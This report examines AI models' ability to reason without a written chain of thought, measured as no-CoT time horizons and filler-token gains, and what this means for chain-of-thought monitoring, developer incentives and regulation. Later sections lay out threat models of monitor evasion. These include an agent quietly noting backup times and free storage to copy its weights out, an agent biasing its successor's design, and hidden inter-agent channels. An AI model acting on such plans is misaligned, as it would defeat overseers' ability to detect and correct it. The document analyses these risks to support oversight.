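A network's depth sets only an upper limit on how much it can reason without writing. Some tasks that take a person many steps, such as nine-digit multiplication, need little depth. Theorists have studied which problems a model can in principle solve in a single forward pass, and since late 2025 other researchers have measured how hard a problem models can solve when they must answer immediately.

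### Problems that fit into a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that, without writing intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems that parallelize well. These are problems that an office of clerks could solve by working in rounds. In each round, every clerk can see all the results of the previous round but can do only something simple with them, such as checking whether most are "yes". The number of rounds must stay fixed however long the input gets. The number of clerks can grow with the input, but no faster than some power of its length.

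Multiplication parallelizes well. So do the counters and the sparse parity problem that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, which helps to explain why small networks could absorb so many written steps on those tasks. A shell game probably does not. Someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps two cups at a time, again and again. As the game gets longer, the number of rounds apparently has to grow with it. (A proof would settle a conjecture in complexity theory, TC0 ≠ NC1, which most theorists believe.)

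Transformers can solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth that may write T tokens can carry out any calculation that takes T elementary logical operations, in effect by writing the result of one operation per token. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that the amount of writing matters. To follow a ball through a game, the model needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the game. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, writing adds little.

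These theorems support Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through text. But they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a network may fail only on inputs far longer than any it will get. In the shell game, two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and two rearrangements amount to another. A network can therefore combine a thousand swaps in pairs, then combine the 500 results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough to find the ball. If each round takes two layers, a 60-layer network has room for 30 rounds, enough for a game of a billion swaps, which is more text than any current model can read.

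Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One example is squaring a large number, keeping the remainder after dividing by another large number, then repeating the process with the remainder. A 60-layer network would run out of layers after a few dozen squarings at most. Nobody knows whether planning a deception is more like the shell game or repeated squaring.

The theorems also concern solutions that are always right, but a model that succeeds half the time can still do harm. They show what a network could compute with suitable weights, but training may never find those weights. Researchers therefore have to test actual models to learn what they can do.

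### How to measure a no-CoT time horizon

Researchers usually measure a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) did this for a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, using a method that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed for models that can reason as long as they like. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median AIME participant would take to solve each problem. A model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is the human solving time at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly when it must answer immediately.

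Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), extended the idea to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and to 43 sets of questions, or benchmarks. These cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and subjects that matter for safety, such as reasoning about scheming. The procedure is:

1. Estimate how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks the researchers had measured times or ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 made the estimates after seeing examples of measured times.
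2. Prompt the model, and restrict the form of its output, so that it cannot write any reasoning before the answer.
3. Fit a curve to the right and wrong answers, and find the time at which it crosses 50%.
4. Repeat the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and answers, to see how far the result moves.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time, which one can write as:

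success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. With h = 3 minutes and b = 1, the model gets 75% of one-minute problems right, 50% of three-minute problems and 25% of nine-minute problems.

Ward and colleagues found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Because human times are uncertain, they also gave each question to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used to answer correctly. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can answer questions without written reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and that figure has doubled every 437 days. The two measures agree reasonably well, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from bad estimates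 of human times.

METR's time horizon for software tasks, in which models can write out their reasoning, doubled about every 182 days. At these rates, the length of tasks that models can do with writing grows fourfold in a year, while the length of those they can do without it doubles. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. Until mid-2026, models therefore grew relatively more dependent on their chain of thought, even as they got better at working without it.

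The model can do in parallel much of what a person does one step at a time, so a three-minute horizon does not mean that it goes through three minutes of human thought. The horizon also reflects memory as well as reasoning, because some of the questions test factual recall. Ward and colleagues consider it a lower bound on what models could do without writing out their reasoning, since reasoning models rarely have to answer at once and better prompts might raise their scores. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to decide to collude with other copies of itself.

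### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 UK AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. This is an 8.6-fold increase from one flagship model to the next. At the rate Ward and colleagues found on their broader set of questions, an increase of that size would have taken a little over three years.

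The institute warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate, since Astra may have seen some of the problems and their answers in training. This could distort a time horizon badly, because recalling the answer to a problem that would take a student an hour counts as an hour of unwritten reasoning. The institute also had little time for its tests.

OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required it to answer immediately with a number, so it could not work through the problem in its answer or in commands to other software.

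UK AISI returned to the measurement in its December report. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the new figures, in time a strong competition student would need, as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. The 6 minutes is the highest value among several earlier models and may not be Sol's, so it does not show that Sol's figure changed. Astra's own figure rose by almost a third, which illustrates that these numbers depend on how they are measured, but the gap between Astra and its predecessors is large in both measurements.

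### An estimate from 37 benchmarks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test that goes beyond competition mathematics, using 37 of the benchmarks from Ward and colleagues' project. Astra answers with a single token in 31 of them and writes a longer answer in the other six. The post concludes that Astra's no-CoT time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

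That estimate depends on hypothetical data that the researchers added. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the suite had few long problems that Astra was bound to fail. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and a fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes with practically no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes.

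They also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks. For benchmarks that start at two hours, the table gives the median over 2,000 resamples, which differs slightly from the single best fit.

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9.4 minutes to 4.9 hours |
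| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 6.8 to 37 minutes |

Readers of the post objected that the data don't support a score of zero on two-hour problems. One thought Astra might well solve about half of them, and would conclude only that its horizon is above eight minutes, if a single horizon makes sense for it. The researchers replied that the curve isn't very informative without the imaginary benchmarks either, and that Astra already does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes.

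Putting the fitted values into the formula shows that both sides have a point. Without the imaginary benchmarks, h is 150 minutes and b is 0.276, so Astra should solve 27% of problems that take a person 96 hours without writing anything, which is very hard to believe. With them, h is 18.7 minutes and b is 0.554, and the curve still predicts 26% on two-hour problems, where the researchers had assumed zero. The lower end of the range is fairly reliable because it hardly changes from row to row, but the upper end comes almost entirely from the assumption.

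The horizon for 80% success changes much less when the imaginary benchmarks are included, rising from about 1 minute to 1.5 minutes. This may be the more relevant number for a plan that has to work. If a plan needs five unwritten judgements, all five are right about 3% of the time when each is right half the time, and 33% of the time when each is right 80% of the time.

### Large gains on some tasks and small ones on others

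An average over so many subjects hides very different results. The table gives the percentage of right answers without a chain of thought.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Following a chain of references (n-hop lookup) | 63 | 100 |
| Visual patterns in grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder patterns in grids (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
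| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Logic puzzles (Puzzle Baron) | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen | 3 | 15 |

In an n-hop lookup, the model has to find an entry that points to a second entry, which points to a third, and so on. Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without a mistake. Sudoku and KenKen, a related puzzle in which groups of cells also have to give certain arithmetic results, often require entering a number, following the consequences and taking it back if they clash. This trial and error may be hard to fit into one pass, but chess also involves looking ahead, and Astra's chess score more than doubled. Recognizing familiar positions may help in chess in a way that it doesn't in KenKen.

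When the researchers calculated a separate horizon for each benchmark, it was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 1.5 minutes for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. Only 16 benchmarks allowed a usable estimate, and their median was two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon. The post recommends using this median for comparison with GPT-5.5. However, the median excludes every benchmark that Astra solved almost perfectly, where its improvement went beyond what the suite can measure, so it must understate the gain.

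On numerical questions about strategic scheming, which bear most directly on oversight, the score rose from 68% to 92%. There were only 106 of these questions, and answering a question about scheming is much easier than planning and carrying out a scheme. OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra still has to write out its reasoning on problems that are hard enough for it.

Part of the difference between the two models may come from how the researchers tested them. They used a new prompt to tell Astra to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking, and took one answer per question. For GPT-5.5, they had used a different prompt and taken eight answers per question. A better prompt could add a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

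### Filler tokens

Extra text can help a model work out more without writing its reasoning, even if the text itself contains none. The same researchers added a list of numbers after each question, counting from 1 up to some number N. These filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but the network computes activations at each one, so it can do more processing on the question before it answers.

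On competition mathematics, Astra's accuracy rose with the amount of filler:

| Filler tokens | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

Counting to 500 raised the score by 12.4 points from 77%, removing more than half of the errors. The same amount of filler added 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond. On the numerical scheming questions, filler lowered the score, with a drop of as much as 14 points at ten tokens.

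In an ordinary transformer, filler adds width to the calculation but no depth, as does anything else that lengthens the prompt. Under the theorems, the network is still limited to problems that parallelize well, but filler lets it do more computation in parallel. The gain in mathematics therefore suggests that many of the problems Astra got wrong needed more parallel work, such as trying several approaches at once, rather than longer chains of steps.

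Adding 500 tokens of filler to a prompt also costs only half a cent at Astra's launch price and causes little delay. The same number of output tokens would cost 2.5 cents and take about nine seconds at 54 tokens a second. A developer who wanted accuracy without the wait could add filler to every prompt, and an observer would learn nothing from it. Ordinary text in a prompt might serve the same purpose. If so, a model working on a long document would already have plenty of room for unwritten reasoning.

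### Possible causes of the jump

Researchers have suggested several reasons why Astra can do so much more without writing. They lead to different expectations:

| If the main cause was | one would expect |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Gains in most subjects, in step with how well a model predicts text, whatever its design |
| Looped layers | The largest gains on long chains of dependent steps, and small ones on recall |
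| Reasoning traces in the training data | The largest gains on the kinds of problem that the traces cover |
| Contamination | Gains on published problems that disappear on new ones |

Better pretraining has the most direct support, because Pachocki and colleagues linked no-CoT reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. The link is plausible because pretraining trains the network to predict each token of its training text in a single pass, without writing anything out first.

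This explanation fits the breadth of Astra's gains, since the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The suddenness of the gains is harder to explain, because the horizon measured by Ward and colleagues rose steadily through seven years of better pretraining and then grew about sixfold between GPT-5.5 and Astra. An unusually large pretraining run could have that effect, but OpenAI's system card describes Astra's training data only in general terms and does not give its scale.

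If Astra uses looping, its gains should be largest on tasks where each step depends on the one before. In the 37-benchmark estimate, Astra did improve most clearly on serial tasks, including n-hop lookups, grid patterns and causal reasoning, where its score rose from 44% to 100%. But other results weaken this evidence. GPT-5.5 already scored close to 100% on several simple tests, which left little room for improvement. Astra also gained 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of knowledge, but only six on Sudoku, which seems to need long chains of deduction.

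An independent programmer tested serial calculation more directly by giving models randomly generated lists of small assignments, such as "b = b − d" and "d = a + 1", and asking for the final value of one variable. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra could sometimes guess the result without following every step, so the programmer made new versions in which such guesses fail. On those, Astra still managed roughly three times as many steps as any other OpenAI model tested, including GPT-4. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone would allow at most twice as many steps, so it could explain only part of the gain.

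Pachocki and colleagues count some architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI writes in its system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains. That control is a different ability, so the statement does not rule out their explanation. The card reports that the two abilities increased together, which leaves open whether they have a common cause.

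The role of reasoning traces is the least tested. Developers have many worked solutions in mathematics and programming, and Astra gained 38 points in competition mathematics and 44 in predicting the results of program test cases. It gained little on crosswords and sudoku, for which developers presumably have fewer traces or less interest in collecting them. Traces could explain this pattern, but so could better pretraining in general, because the web has more mathematics than puzzles such as KenKen. Pachocki and colleagues link model-generated data to greater control over the chain of thought, but their summary does not list such data among the causes of better no-CoT reasoning. Traces could still contribute indirectly by lowering perplexity.

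Contamination probably inflates some of the numbers, but it cannot account for the whole jump, because models could not have memorized the answers to randomly generated calculations. Ward and colleagues also keep their datasets private, although several consist of questions that have long been public. In the filler experiment, Astra seems to have calculated the answers to at least an eighth of the competition problems, since a model that had memorized an answer should not need 500 extra tokens to produce it. The experiment does not show how Astra got the other 77% right. Testing it on competition problems written after its training would be a much better way to find out.

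On present evidence, better pretraining is the most likely main cause, though changes in architecture also contributed somewhat. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects for Astra, because that would require comparing two versions of the model with the same training data and different architectures.

### Whether cost pressure played a part

None of this evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra to reason without writing in order to save money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in an issue brief that technical and commercial pressures could stop written reasoning from showing how models think. That is a reasonable forecast, but nobody has traced Astra's ability to reason without writing to such a pressure. Even if tokens were free, a developer who only wanted a more capable model would also have lowered its perplexity.

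OpenAI does advertise Astra's speed, but it has turned down the most obvious way to make money from the new ability. Customers could switch off GPT-5.5's reasoning altogether, but the company has no plans to offer that setting for Astra. (In practice this is a weak barrier. At low effort, with the prompt about immediate recall, Astra wrote no reasoning in any of about 71,000 test answers.)

Cost could have had a less direct effect. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a large model thinking briefly is cheaper than a small one thinking at length. A company that chooses the large model for that reason also gets a model that can do more in each pass, whether or not it wanted that. A length penalty would also push a model to do more in each pass. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the content of its chain of thought, but the card does not discuss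 a length penalty in that context.

It is easier to show the influence in the other direction, where better unwritten reasoning makes written reasoning harder to justify financially. Suppose that the written reasoning in the earlier example, which costs $0.08 per question, would get every competition problem right. For a model that scores 39% without it, as GPT-5.5 does, each additional right answer costs $0.13. For a model that scores 77%, the cost is $0.35, and with 500 filler tokens, which raise the score to about 89%, it is roughly $0.76. So even if cost had nothing to do with Astra's new ability, a developer whose customers value a right answer at $0.50 now has a reason to drop written reasoning on such problems, which it did not have with GPT-5.5.

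## Will these pressures end the dependence on written reasoning, and when?

Dropping the written reasoning on competition problems would change little if models still had to write on everything harder. The argument that they will stop depending on it altogether has five premises:

1. Written reasoning is a large cost.
2. Methods exist that remove it without much loss of quality.
3. These methods extend to the long tasks that earn developers the most.
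4. Developers will adopt them even though they lose oversight.
5. The text that remains is too little to reveal a harmful plan.

The claim about long tasks is the weakest, because nobody has shown a model doing hours of work without writing down its intermediate results. A more modest conclusion, that observers can learn less from written reasoning with each generation of models, depends on very little of this argument. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale up, and draganover collects evidence that every improvement in predicting text makes models better at working without writing, which would happen even if tokens were free.

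### How far cost and method carry the argument

Written reasoning can make a simple request 17 times as expensive, and monitoring that reasoning adds to the cost. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the Astra model, that it now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, at significant compute cost. TNW puts the compute cost of OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems at 20%. A model that wrote less would cost less to run and monitor.

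But output of every kind makes up only about two fifths of an agent's bill, and developers can save much of that by shortening the reasoning instead of removing it. Spending on monitoring also counts against the argument. A company that spends a fifth more on compute to monitor its models presumably thinks that what it learns is worth about that much. It learns some of this from the models' actions rather than their written reasoning, but a design that saved 10% and left no reasoning to read would still look like a poor trade.

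Methods that eliminate written reasoning entirely work on narrow tasks but tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, while those that work more generally still leave a few hundred tokens of it. Reasoning in vectors might do better. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) predicts that competition will favour it because language is a bottleneck, but notes that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model uses it. Better pretraining is the only method known to have worked at the frontier, and it has made written reasoning unnecessary for problems that take a person minutes, but not for those that take days.

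### Why long tasks keep producing text

Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. It searches the code for the payment routine, reads several files, writes and runs a test that reproduces the fault, changes a line of code and runs the test again. The commands and their results are all text. Even if the agent wrote no reasoning, 50 commands of 40 tokens each would leave a record of 2,000 tokens, plus everything the tools returned.

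The agent can't avoid this by thinking harder, because it has to run the test to learn the result. Extra layers or loops help with steps the network could work out for itself, but much of a long task consists of gathering information it doesn't have.

An ordinary transformer also has to write because long serial reasoning must pass through text, so 50 silent steps in a row don't add up to one silent calculation 50 times as deep. If later work builds on a conclusion, it has to be written somewhere, such as in a command, a code comment, a file name or a note. On a very long task, the agent may need to write more, because the history can outgrow what the model can take in at once, and many agents then continue from a written summary.

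Today's AI systems store their memories and communicate with one another in text, but developers could change that. Future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts at AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities for UK AISI. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds that one agent might pass part of its key-value cache to another. This could carry a lot of hidden communication while barely increasing opaque serial depth, so a company could report a reassuringly low depth even if its agents were exchanging information that nobody can read.

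To remove text from long tasks, then, a developer would have to replace the reasoning within each step, the notes between steps and the messages between agents. Each replacement might save tokens or preserve more information than text does. But a newer model, another company's model or a person can also read a written note, whereas a vector can normally be used only by the network that produced it or one trained to read it. A company that stored its agents' memories as vectors and replaced its models every few months would have to translate those memories each time.

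The text that remains in long tasks may be the less revealing kind. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that monitorability is declining partly because models' reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use. OpenAI can leave the chain of thought unsupervised during training, but it has to grade a message to a customer because the message is part of the work. If agents do more of their thinking in messages and shared documents, monitors will have plenty to read, but models will have been trained to make much of that text acceptable.

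### Whether developers will give up oversight

Some developers and their staff have expressed support for restraint. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had around forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon among others. According to TNW's summary, they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding what to train or release. The researchers' recommendations did not bind their employers. OpenAI has since called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. In Astra's system card, it says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

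Developers also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning in text. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July if it had been running. To protect its own systems as well as other people's, a company that lets thousands of agents work on its code needs to know what they are doing. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. If he is right, developers might take longer to deploy a model that nobody can monitor, even if it runs faster.

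The trouble is that each developer bears only part of the harm from lost oversight but gets all of the business it wins by being faster. Take two developers of equal size, and suppose that one that switches to unreadable reasoning while its rival does not will take $2 billion a year in sales from that rival. Switching also costs a developer $1 billion a year in accidents and investigations, and costs the public a further $3 billion. The table shows what the first developer gains or loses each year, in billions of dollars:

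| | Rival keeps readable reasoning | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps readable reasoning | 0 | −2 |
| First developer switches | +1 | −1 |

Each developer is $1 billion better off if it switches away from readable text, whatever the other does. If both switch, each ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had, and the public loses $6 billion. A developer that stays with readable text on principle loses $2 billion a year to a competitor that switches, and its investors may not tolerate that for long.

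If the extra speed moved only half a billion dollars in sales, neither developer would switch. The measured benefits of looping are modest so far, which may be partly why developers have held back. They would also have more reason to hold back if they bore more of the cost themselves, for example through liability for accidents or the loss of customers who refuse to use agents that nobody can monitor.

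Restraint is also easier to sustain when each company can see what the others are doing, which at present they mostly can't. Pachocki responded within hours to September reports that Astra used looped layers. According to TNW, he wrote that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability started by confused reporting. His fear was reasonable because, in the example above, a developer that wrongly believes its rival has switched has as much reason to switch as one that is right.

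Reputational pressure has proved a weak deterrent to releasing models that are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI drew heavy criticism after reporting Astra's lower monitorability but had released the model anyway, and they conclude that such pressure may not be enough. Other leading developers have also released such models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although it says the reasoning is still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

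This shows that developers will accept some loss of oversight as a side effect of making a model more capable. It is weaker evidence that they would choose a design whose main drawback is that people can't read its reasoning. Kahn reports that OpenAI deliberately limited Astra's looping to keep its reasoning legible, which suggests that at least one developer still distinguishes between the two. But OpenAI's employees don't all agree on keeping reasoning readable. In the September dispute, some argued publicly that readable reasoning was always too fragile to build safety on and that the field should not treat it as a principle. Others replied that even if it will eventually fail as a safety tool, that is no reason to break it early.

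### Rules and agreements in 2026

No rule or agreement made public by early December 2026 appears to require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. The closest is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to TNW, signatories, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must cover evaluations, safety measures and outside evaluators' findings, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A regulator could learn from this that a model had become harder to monitor. But this is only a reporting requirement, and the samples can't show reasoning that the model no longer writes out.

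Within the industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to use monitorability scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. Developers face no penalty for ignoring this advice. The brief also counts the loss of monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning until methods for reading a network's internals offer similar insight.

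Pachocki goes further, proposing to turn the companies' own safety commitments into widely mandated standards that developers must meet before continuing, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the case in legal terms, arguing that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny.

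People who agree that a rule is needed disagree about what it should restrict. One option is to restrict designs. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for policymakers by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, concentrates on architectures that don't use a chain of thought. A companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, describes these as the most concerning route because vectors are so hard for people to interpret. A ban on such designs would be fairly simple to state, but it would do nothing about a model like Astra if better pretraining is the main reason it can work without written reasoning.

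The other approach is to restrict results. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that laboratories agree to use a model internally only if it cannot complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when skilled testers are trying to get it to succeed. The monitor may use any interpretability technique the laboratory has. People who distrust chains of thought and people who rely on them could both sign this without conceding the argument. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the tests. One reply argued that monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggested an agreement on both results and architecture.

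Either kind of agreement needs information that outsiders can trust. Redwood Research suggests that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products around it. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements, might be enough for an outside evaluator to check the reports without seeing the architecture. Redwood also suggests checking whether a new method improves what a model can do without a chain of thought faster than it improves the model's overall ability. This would catch changes in training that don't affect opaque serial depth.

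Davies and Bearman found this kind of reporting feasible. They used five indicators: outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture, how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October and found that each indicator was reported by at least one company, but no company reported all five. These disclosures were voluntary and rested largely on private tests that outsiders can't repeat. They think shared disclosure would help developers who hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without assurance that their competitors are doing the same.

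### How much planning fits between readable words

If developers adopt such methods, agents could silently do work that would take a person several minutes, write a command, and then work silently again. Over a long task, this might look like hours of hidden planning.

The curve that researchers fitted to Astra's results on 37 benchmarks gives a rough idea of what this would achieve. It has a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554. Solving the formula for time gives the longest problem that the model can do at a given success rate. The table applies this to a plan of 20 silent steps that must all succeed:

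| Success rate per step | Human time per step | Total for 20 steps | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 minutes | 6.2 hours | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.5 minutes | 31 minutes | 1% |
| 90% | 21 seconds | 7 minutes | 12% |
| 95% | 5.5 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 36% |
| 99% | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds | 82% |

For an even chance of completing the plan, each step would have to take less than three seconds of human thought, and the whole plan less than a minute. By this measure, a horizon of many minutes allows very little reliable planning.

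This is probably too reassuring. The curve mixes subjects Astra is good at with puzzles it often fails even when they are short, and a harmful plan might draw mainly on Astra's strengths. Agents can also notice that a step has failed and try again. And if 10,000 copies of the model attempted a plan with a 1% chance of success, about a hundred would succeed, although most of the 9,900 failed attempts would presumably leave evidence.

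However, doing six hours of human work in 20 silent pieces doesn't necessarily show that a model can carry out a six-hour plan silently. If the pieces build on one another, the model has to use text to carry something from each piece to the next. Otherwise, it has only made 20 short judgements.

Written reasoning can serve a harmful plan without looking harmful. An agent that intends to copy its weights to an outside computer might note when the nightly backup runs, which machine has 400 GB free and which account can write to it. An honest system administrator would write down the same things. The agent depends on these written notes, but the purpose that connects them could be simple enough for the model to work out afresh in each forward pass. OpenAI found no hidden reasoning inside Astra's ordinary text and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little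 reasoning. That inference is too strong if a model can write useful reasoning openly and leave out only its purpose.

The October 2026 study by Bürger and colleagues helps to sort these cases. Besides the failures with thyroid diagnoses, where the model needed its written reasoning, they found similar ones for age and sex in a second medical test, with 48 possible conditions. To explain why monitoring fails in such cases and works in others, they distinguish four levels of necessity:

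- At level 0, the model could give the answer without any written reasoning.
- At level 1, it needs the text to reach the answer, but not to deal with the thing the monitor is looking for.
- At level 2, the model cannot deal with that thing separately from the text, but it may have only a slight influence spread over many forward passes.
- At level 3, it takes up a long run of consecutive forward passes of its own.

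Their experiments show failures at the first three levels. They think long enough runs at level 3 are monitorable, and cite 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues that very probably reached that level and in which monitors did almost perfectly. The hypothesis does not cover models whose training has put pressure on the content of their reasoning, models with strong control over what they write, or reasoning that people can't read. Astra has much more control over what it writes than its predecessor, so the second exception may already matter.

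Harmful behaviour could fall at any of the levels. An agent would need to reason at length to work out from scratch how to get its weights past an unfamiliar security system, which is level 3. An agent that helps to train its successor and slightly favours designs that share its own preferences would be at level 2, where the study found that the text can be almost useless. An agent may need no text at all to take an obvious opportunity to cheat. Nobody has yet measured at which levels real cases of misbehaviour fall.

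UK AISI's latest results, as 凤凰网 reports them, also suggest that complexity makes a model easier to catch: models struggle to keep a topic out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and monitors that saw only actions caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated operations. The premise that too little text will remain is therefore probably false for long and original plans, but probably true for biases and simple opportunism. Whether biases and simple opportunism could do catastrophic damage depends more on how much authority people give AI systems than on the systems' architecture.

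### Forecasts and what has happened since

The best-known dated forecast is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional leading company, aided by thousands of AI researchers, adds a channel to its model in March 2027 that passes vectors from one step to the next alongside the written text. When news of Astra's looped layers broke in September 2026, one of the forecasters thought such a channel had arrived six months early, but he changed his mind after Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth. As of early December, no developer has confirmed using such a channel in a frontier model, and the scenario's date is less than four months away.

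Forecasts of how much models could do without written reasoning have instead been too low. An earlier projection put the no-CoT time horizon at seven minutes by 2028. This fits the trend Ward and colleagues measured, which passes seven minutes about 15 months after GPT-5.5. But UK AISI already put Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes on competition mathematics. The projection covered a broader range of tasks, but even the low end of a broader estimate, from 37 benchmarks, puts Astra at eight minutes or more. The projection was therefore too slow by more than a year, and perhaps by several years.

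OpenAI was too optimistic about a related limitation, models' difficulty controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this difficulty reassuring for safety. Six months later, Astra turned out to be far better at such control than earlier models.

In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. They gave no dates, but rated how likely each was to happen before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55% to 75% chance. They concluded that oversight would probably get worse unless people intervened, and that newer methods were not ready to take over. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace text. UK AISI's summary of the project, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, added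 that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time. It also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

The institute's December results, from Taylor and colleagues, matched the direction they had predicted in May, and the change was, if anything, faster than they had predicted. But OpenAI and UK AISI detected Astra's change in tests they ran before its release.

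The most pessimistic dated forecast came from a commentator who reviewed Astra's system card in September 2026. He wrote that if gains in capability alone explain the decline, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless people find a way to improve it, and might not last six months. Three months later, it is too early to judge the forecast. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself, according to 凤凰网. The forecast depends on nobody finding an improvement, and Bakker and Anwar have shown on smaller models that further training can restore part of what was lost.

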